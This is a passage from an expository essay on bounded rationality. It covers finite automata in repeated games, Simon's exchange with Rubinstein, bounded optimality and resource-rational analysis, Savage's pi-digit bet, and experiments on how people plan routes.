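|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 1 | 30 |
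| Stop in round 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Stop in round 9 | 9 | 29 |
| Stop in round 1 | 1 | 5 |

Stopping in the last round is the only strategy that beats never stopping, and it requires counting to ten. Let *T* be the number of rounds and *B* the largest number of states a machine may have. If *B* is at least *T*, the only equilibrium is for both players to stop in the first round. If *B* is smaller than *T*, there are exactly two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, both stop in the first round, and in the other, both continue to the end. Limiting both players to nine states instead of ten therefore allows them to earn 30 points each instead of 1, but doesn't guarantee it.

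The counting argument also applies to the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Suppose both machines have at least two states but fewer than *T*, and both cooperate until the other defects. Defecting only in the last round would gain a point, but neither machine can count that far. Defecting one round earlier gains one point and then loses two. Cooperation throughout is therefore an equilibrium.

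Cooperation can survive even if the machines are large enough to count the rounds. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). As Rubinstein states the result, if the limit on states is polynomial in *T* (*T*² or *T*³, for example) and *T* is large enough, the game has an equilibrium in randomized strategies whose outcome is close to full cooperation. The players start by sending each other randomly chosen messages, coded as a short series of moves, and each punishes the other for failing to repeat the message. A machine needs states to handle all the messages it might receive, and a player who uses those states to count rounds will probably fail to answer correctly. A later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extends the result to two-person games in general. It requires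 only that the limit on one of the machines grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach the full range of feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can secure alone, so cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes.

In Simon's scissors, the length of the game belongs to the environment blade and the number of states in a player's machine to the computation blade. Neither number alone is enough to predict what the players will do, because a nine-state machine can exploit its partner at the end of an eight-round game but not a ten-round one.

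Penalizing players for each state in their machines has a different effect from limiting the number of states. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a known end, two machines that cooperate until the other defects never use their punishing state. If states are penalized, each player will drop it, removing the threat that sustained cooperation. Players can still cooperate if both machines use the punishing state to defect once at the start, then cooperate for as long as the other does. But each machine must keep that state after the opening. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had required each player's machine to be optimal at every stage of the game, and players can't cooperate under that rule.

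Rubinstein didn't think limits on counting explain why people cooperate in games of known length. He doubted that people would stop at once even in a short game that they had the time and ability to analyze. He thought the real problem was that reasoning backward from the last round, though standard in mathematics, isn't part of ordinary human thinking.

Another awkward feature of the models is that the player who selects the limited machine solves a harder problem than a player in the standard theory, because they have to weigh payoff against complexity. Rubinstein defended this as a fair description of someone who usually follows a routine and occasionally thinks hard about which routine to follow. In a review also titled *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the economist Daniel Friedman (1998) thought it more plausible that people arrive at their routines by learning or evolution, which Rubinstein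 had left out of the book.

### The letters

Simon read a draft of Rubinstein's book and found "much to disagree with". In the final chapter, Rubinstein printed excerpts from Simon's letters of December 1996 and February 1997 and replied to them.

Simon first complained that the draft lacked evidence. Apart from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, he found little in it beyond remarks that some phenomenon is common, and his scientific training made him ask, "How do you know?" He wrote that his own idea of bounded rationality had come from watching how the city government of Milwaukee drew up its budgets. He also objected that Rubinstein had ignored decades of work in psychology and artificial intelligence, including computer programs that simulate in detail how people solve problems. He thought that economics had enough models for the time being and that "we need evidence that will tell us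 what models are worth building".

Rubinstein replied that he and Simon disagreed about the purpose of economic theory. Economists may use a model to predict behavior, to advise people, to sharpen their own intuitions, or to connect the concepts people use when they think about economic life. He attributed the first two aims to Simon and claimed the last for his book. For example, Harold Hotelling's model of shops on a main street shows why sellers who want a larger share of customers move toward the middle. Real sellers have other motives and may locate elsewhere, but the model still clarifies how this motive affects their choice. Rubinstein likewise found satisficing interesting because it sounds like a reasonable part of how people decide, whether or not anyone has shown that it is common.

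Each of them also listed the questions that he thought the study of bounded rationality should answer:

| Simon | Rubinstein |
|---|---|
| Which reasoning procedures do people actually use, and why? How do their social environment and history affect these procedures, and how do computers change them? | How are different kinds of reasoning procedures related? |
| What are the economic consequences of using these procedures and not others? What do current models get wrong about them? | How sensitive are standard economic models to elements of bounded rationality? |
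| Which psychological and social mechanisms explain the existence and structure of economic institutions? | Do procedural elements explain the existence of economic institutions? |

Simon's question in the first row is about both blades of the scissors, the procedures in people's heads and the surroundings that shape them, while Rubinstein's question could be answered without observing anyone.

Early in the book, however, Rubinstein wrote that an understanding of decision procedures should rest on empirical or experimental study, because theorists need some guidance in choosing among the many ways to depart from the idealized agent. In his reply he agreed with Simon that such departures need some basis in observation, but he wanted observation only to confirm the basic ingredients, such as people's tendency to simplify a problem or look for reasons. He did not want to use the detailed simulations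 that Simon recommended, which he thought might imitate behavior well but were inconvenient for proving theorems. He admitted that he didn't know the literature on them well.

### Which objections survive the reply

Simon's call for facts instead of models depends most on his view of theory. The proof that fixed-order satisficing meets the consistency condition is valid whether or not anyone satisfices, and no experiment could replace it. It matters to economists because it shows that observed choices alone may not reveal whether people maximize.

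Simon's complaint about psychology and artificial intelligence applies only in part. A theorist who wants to know how two procedures are logically related doesn't need to simulate a particular person solving a puzzle. But Rubinstein selects procedures because they seem natural, and psychologists study which procedures are natural for human beings. His judgment may be good, but theorists with different intuitions would have no way to settle the matter with him.

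Simon's demand for evidence is his strongest objection, because Rubinstein relies on factual claims himself. Rubinstein rejected the counting explanation of cooperation, arguing that people don't ordinarily reason backward from the last round, and experiments can test that claim. His question about institutions is also factual. A model can show that standard contracts *could* exist because they simplify decisions, but only evidence can show that they do exist for that reason.

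Reviewers mostly sided with Simon. Friedman thought Simon "has the stronger case", but added that experiments are more likely to succeed when researchers have a broader range of models to draw on. Cosma Shalizi, in a 1999 review also titled *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, admired the mathematics and recommended the tools to designers of artificial agents. But he was "flabbergasted" that Rubinstein built his models so carefully and worried so little about whether their basic ideas were true.

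Abdolkarim Sadrieh (1999), in another review titled *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, was more even-handed. He called Rubinstein's approach "conjectural" and Simon's "behavioral", and pointed out that researchers had not tested all the behavioral models either. For Sadrieh, the difference is that behavioral models are meant to be tested. P-2 could belong to either approach. Rubinstein needs it only to be plausible and to lead to a theorem, while Simon would want to check it by observing how people sell their houses.

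## Should a bounded agent be judged against an ideal one?

Simon and Rubinstein argued about how to study satisficing. Whether a satisficer does anything wrong is a separate question, and the answer depends on which circumstances a critic takes as given. A critic who takes the bus service as given won't call a traveler irrational for missing a bus that never came. If the critic also takes the traveler's poor memory for timetables as given, much of what looked like bad reasoning becomes part of the problem the traveler had to solve.

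### Where one blade ends and the other begins

In any problem of choice, some things are fixed and others are up to the agent. It seems natural to call the fixed things the environment. Simon pointed out in 1955 that the environment in this sense "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed and its limited ability to calculate both restrict what it can do, much as a river does.

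Simon later defined substantive rationality as depending on the agent only through its goals, and otherwise on the environment. If that environment includes the agent's own memory and speed, the two blades of the scissors, environment and computation, are no longer separate. We can then redescribe a bounded agent as one that optimizes under constraints.

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) describe what they call the standard view, in which a theorist works out what an agent without limits would do, then uses the real agent's limits to explain why it does something else. They instead put the limits into the definition of rational behavior, so that a bounded agent should do whatever the best program for its particular mind would do.

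People can also appear to have a mental limit when psychologists test them in an environment unlike the one they are used to. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a digit on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 7 on the back. The answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with a digit other than 7 breaks the rule. In one study, 4% of participants gave this answer, while 46% chose A and 7.

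Psychologists took such results as evidence that people are weak at deduction. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the puzzle like everyday questions about causes, where the properties are usually rare and the aim is to learn as much as possible. Lewis and colleagues reworked this idea without any limits on calculation. If each property belongs to one object in ten, turning over A and 7 scores 36.4 on their measure of information, and turning over A and 2 scores 30.3. If each belongs to six in ten, A and 2 scores 86.3 and A and 7 scores 46.3. The popular answer is still wrong for the question as worded, and the model doesn't explain the 33% who chose only the A. But it shows that an error need not come from limits on computation, the second blade of Simon's scissors.

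### The idealized agent as the standard

One view is that real agents should be judged by how closely they approximate an ideal one. This assumes that the right choice doesn't depend on who is choosing, and that being closer to the ideal is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps this position by separating three kinds of theory. A normative theory supplies the standard for evaluating a decision, a prescriptive theory advises particular agents on what to do, and a descriptive theory covers what they actually do. Peano's axioms, which define arithmetic on the natural numbers, are the standard for children and adults alike, but they are a poor place to start teaching six-year-olds. Similarly, if people can't calculate like the idealized agent, then the ideal is a poor description of them and poor advice for them, but it can still be the right standard for evaluating their decisions.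 In their early work, Simon and the statistician I. J. Good both kept the maximization of expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as the standard, even while they stressed the effort needed to apply it.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideals in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Ideal epistemologists set human limitations aside and investigate pure rationality of belief, while non-ideal epistemologists look for norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. Logical omniscience, a typical ideal norm, requires believers to accept everything that follows from what they already believe. *Robustness and the distinctive properties of epistemic ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that philosophers must check whether results about idealized believers hold in other conditions, and that even the fundamental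 nature of norms for belief can't be understood without non-ideal epistemology.

The demand for checking is reasonable, because moving closer to the ideal can make things worse. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Similarly, a doctor who knows that she makes mistakes after a night shift should ask a colleague to check her dose calculations, although an ideal doctor, who makes no mistakes, would have no reason to ask. The comparison with arithmetic fails here because a patient's condition may change while the doctor works, whereas a sum stays the same while a child works on it.

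### Optimizing with the limits included

A second position keeps optimization and treats the agent's limits as part of the problem. In economics, George Stigler (1961) argued that because searching takes time, a buyer should keep comparing prices only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of another visit. On this view, which the Encyclopedia also attributes to Kenneth Arrow, boundedly rational agents do maximize utility, given all their constraints.

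Simon had already done such a calculation for his house seller. Suppose, for illustration, that one offer arrives each day, that every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that the house must be sold by Friday. On Friday the seller must accept any offer, which will be $15,000 on average, so on Thursday the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time Thursday's offer is higher, averaging $17,500, and half the time the seller waits and gets an average of $15,000 on Friday. A seller who waits until Thursday can therefore expect $16,250 on average, and should refuse anything less on Wednesday.

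The aspiration level is now itself an optimum. But Simon noted that a seller needs almost complete information about future offers to find it, though not to use it afterwards. His central argument was that organisms generally don't know the cost of further search. He therefore separated the question of how they should act within their limits from how their choices look "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". Lewis and colleagues cite his remark about the organism's skin as an early version of their own view. That reading is reasonable, but Simon's argument about unknown costs also counts against asking the agent to do the optimizing.

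Russell and Subramanian avoid asking this of the agent. Working in artificial intelligence, they proposed to optimize the agent's program rather than its individual actions. Let *M* be a machine, *L*(*M*) the set of programs it can run, and *E* the environments it may face, with their probabilities. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the average value of what happens when *M* runs the program *l* in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

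*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all *l* in *L*(*M*)

where "argmax" means the program that makes *V* largest. The machine and the environment both appear in the formula, so it contains both of Simon's blades, and a change in either can change which program is best. The corresponding formula for a perfectly rational agent has no *M* in it. Some machine can always meet the bounded standard, because the formula compares only programs that *M* can run.

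Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, brought this idea to psychology. For a single decision, they look for the heuristic *h* that maximizes

expected value of the result of *h* − expected cost of using *h*

Making a decision takes time and mental resources that the person can't use for other decisions. Lieder and Griffiths call bounded optimality a realistic normative standard when it is combined with reasonable assumptions about people's capacities. A few paragraphs later, they write that resource rationality is a "methodological device" for building models and not a new standard for assessing human judgment. These two uses need different support, because a model can help a psychologist discover how people think even if it doesn't show how they should think.

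### Gigerenzer's objection to optimizing

Gigerenzer rejects optimization as the standard, with or without constraints, when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are unknown. Finding an optimum requires a definite set of options with definite outcomes and probabilities, which someone choosing a career or a spouse does not have. Accounting for the time and effort of thinking makes the problem harder, because the agent must also know the value of further thinking before doing it. Gigerenzer argues that a procedure should instead be judged against rival procedures in the environment where people use it, as in the tests where take-the-best did well against regression.

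Lieder and Griffiths concede that their formula assumes known outcomes and probabilities, so they offer a second version, in which a heuristic need only be the best one given what the agent has learned about its environment through experience and evolution. This is more realistic, but it still averages over possible environments, so someone has to assign each one a probability. Gigerenzer's standard doesn't require these probabilities, but it does require that someone eventually learn the right answers so that the procedures can be scored. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because it can only show that a procedure is the best of those tested.

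### A bet on a digit of pi

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests all three positions. A person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a person who fully complies with expected utility theory has to compute it, even if the effort is worth more than the prize. Suppose the prize is $10 and the computation takes $20 worth of effort. Guessing wins about $1 on average, while computing the digit loses $10.

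A defender of the idealized agent can consistently say that the guesser's beliefs fall short of the standard and that guessing is still good advice. But distance from the ideal is an odd measure of how well someone has reasoned. If the digit is in fact 7, a person who becomes 90% sure of a 7 for no reason is closer to the ideal agent's certainty than a person who gives each digit one chance in ten.

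If the theory includes the cost of computation, guessing is the better choice. Savage suspected that such a theory would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. One difficulty is that the figure of $1 depends on giving a probability of one in ten to a statement that is necessarily true or necessarily false, which the standard theory forbids. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals too little for the bettor to work it out. The bettor can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, although, as the Encyclopedia observes, this is a different question from what the digit is.

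Bounded optimality offers another solution, because it lets a designer treat uncertainty about mathematics as a frequency in the environment. The designer can ask how often a program that always answers 7 would win over many such bets, rather than how probable it is that this digit is a 7. About a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s, which suggests the program would win about a tenth of the bets.

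Gigerenzer's objection is weak in this bet, where the prize and the cost are known. It is stronger if the bettor has no idea how long the computation will take, because the bettor then can't compare the two plans and can only follow a rule of thumb that has worked before.

### Deciding how long to think

Deciding whether to think longer also takes thought. A bettor deciding whether to spend a minute on the digit has already spent a few seconds on that decision, and could first have asked whether it was worth those seconds. The same question arises at every level. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding which calculations to make is often harder than the original problem.

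The designer can avoid this regress by choosing the program in advance. The designer compares whole programs, including any rules they contain for when to stop thinking, by their results over all the situations the machine will meet. The machine then runs the best one without calculating whether doing so is worthwhile. Finding that program may take a great deal of computation, but as Lewis and colleagues stress, the agent doesn't have to do it. For Lieder and Griffiths, evolution, cognitive development and learning fill the designer's role. They differ mainly in this from Stigler, whose buyer has to solve the optimization problem without a designer.

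A person in an unfamiliar situation still can't tell from the formula whether a habit that worked well elsewhere will work there. People are also partly their own designers, and revising their methods takes some of the same limited time they have for using them. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational mind might need heuristics for choosing heuristics. At some point it has to act on a rule it hasn't examined, which ends the regress in practice but doesn't show that the rule was a good one.

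According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work on bounded inquiry, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we can explain why agents inquire, adjust their beliefs and deliberate responsibly without any specifically epistemic norms for inquiry. If he is right, whether to keep calculating is a question about how to spend limited time, and an ideal that concerns only belief can't settle it.

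### What the amount of thinking reveals

Suppose that *t* steps of thought yield 100(1 − 2^−*t*) points and that each step costs 5. The fourth step adds 6.25 points, so it is worth taking. The fifth adds only about 3.1, so it isn't. Now change one thing at a time. Either the cost rises to 20 per step, or the cost stays at 5 and the machine becomes twice as fast, so that *t* steps yield 100(1 − 4^−*t*) points. The table gives the points left after paying for thought:

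| Steps | Original case | Cost rises to 20 | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 65.0 | **35.0** | **83.8** |
| 3 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 83.4 |
| 4 | **73.8** | 13.8 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 71.9 | −3.1 | 74.9 |

Four steps are best in the original case, and two are best after either change. The higher cost changes the task environment, and the faster machine changes computational capabilities. An observer who only counts steps sees the agent go from four to two and can't tell which blade changed. The observer could tell from the quality of the answers, since two steps yield 75 points before costs on the old machine and 93.75 on the new one.

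A third possibility is that the agent faces the original problem and simply stops too soon, ending up with 65 points instead of 73.8. A theorist who assumes that the agent is optimal will never reach this conclusion, and will infer a higher cost instead. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge that in theories of their kind, the assumption of optimality is not under test, and a failed prediction is an opportunity to revise the assumed limits. That is a sensible way to look for limits, but it can't show that people are rational unless someone measures the limits independently.

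Lewis and colleagues describe a real case in which limits and strategy are hard to tell apart. Participants responded to a tone aloud and to a visual pattern with a button press. They earned more for fast responses but lost points for giving them in the wrong order. Many psychologists saw the typical delays in such tasks as evidence that the mind can select only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues compared the best program for a machine with this bottleneck to the best program for a machine without it, and both produced the delays. It can make sense to delay the second response to avoid reversing the order, even for a mind that could select both at once.

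### Planning a route, one click at a time

An experiment published in 2022 made some of this hidden thinking visible. Its 95 participants each planned 25 three-move routes through a web for a cartoon spider. Each of the web's 16 locations hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving the spider, participants could click on locations to reveal their values, starting next to the spider and working outward. Each click caused a three-second delay, which represented the effort of thinking one step further.

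The researchers calculated the highest average score that any planner could achieve with a given number of clicks. Participants scored 0.92 points per route below this maximum and 4.94 points above what random clicking would have earned. On average, 81.5% of their clicks extended a route that looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal model fit 45 participants best, and versions of a simple rule that always explores the most promising route best fit another 41.

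People also adjusted to the environment. In a follow-up with 298 participants, the large gains and losses came at the start of each route for one group and at the end for another. The first group tended to compare the starts of different routes, while the second tended to follow a single route to its end. No one simple search rule matched both groups, but the optimal model did.

The gap of 0.92 points measures how well participants used their clicks, not whether they made the right number. To judge the number, the researchers would need to know how much each person minded a three-second wait, which they estimated from that person's own clicks. The screen also kept revealed values in view, so the task put little strain on memory.

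In a later experiment, participants could click anywhere from the start. When large values were equally likely at every distance, they checked locations in travel order 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. The researchers suggested that people may find it harder to plan out of order. If so, the participants were using their minds well, and the model should include this difficulty as another limit. But they may equally have been following a habit that happened to do little harm in this task. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring, in a separate task, how hard people find it to plan out of order.
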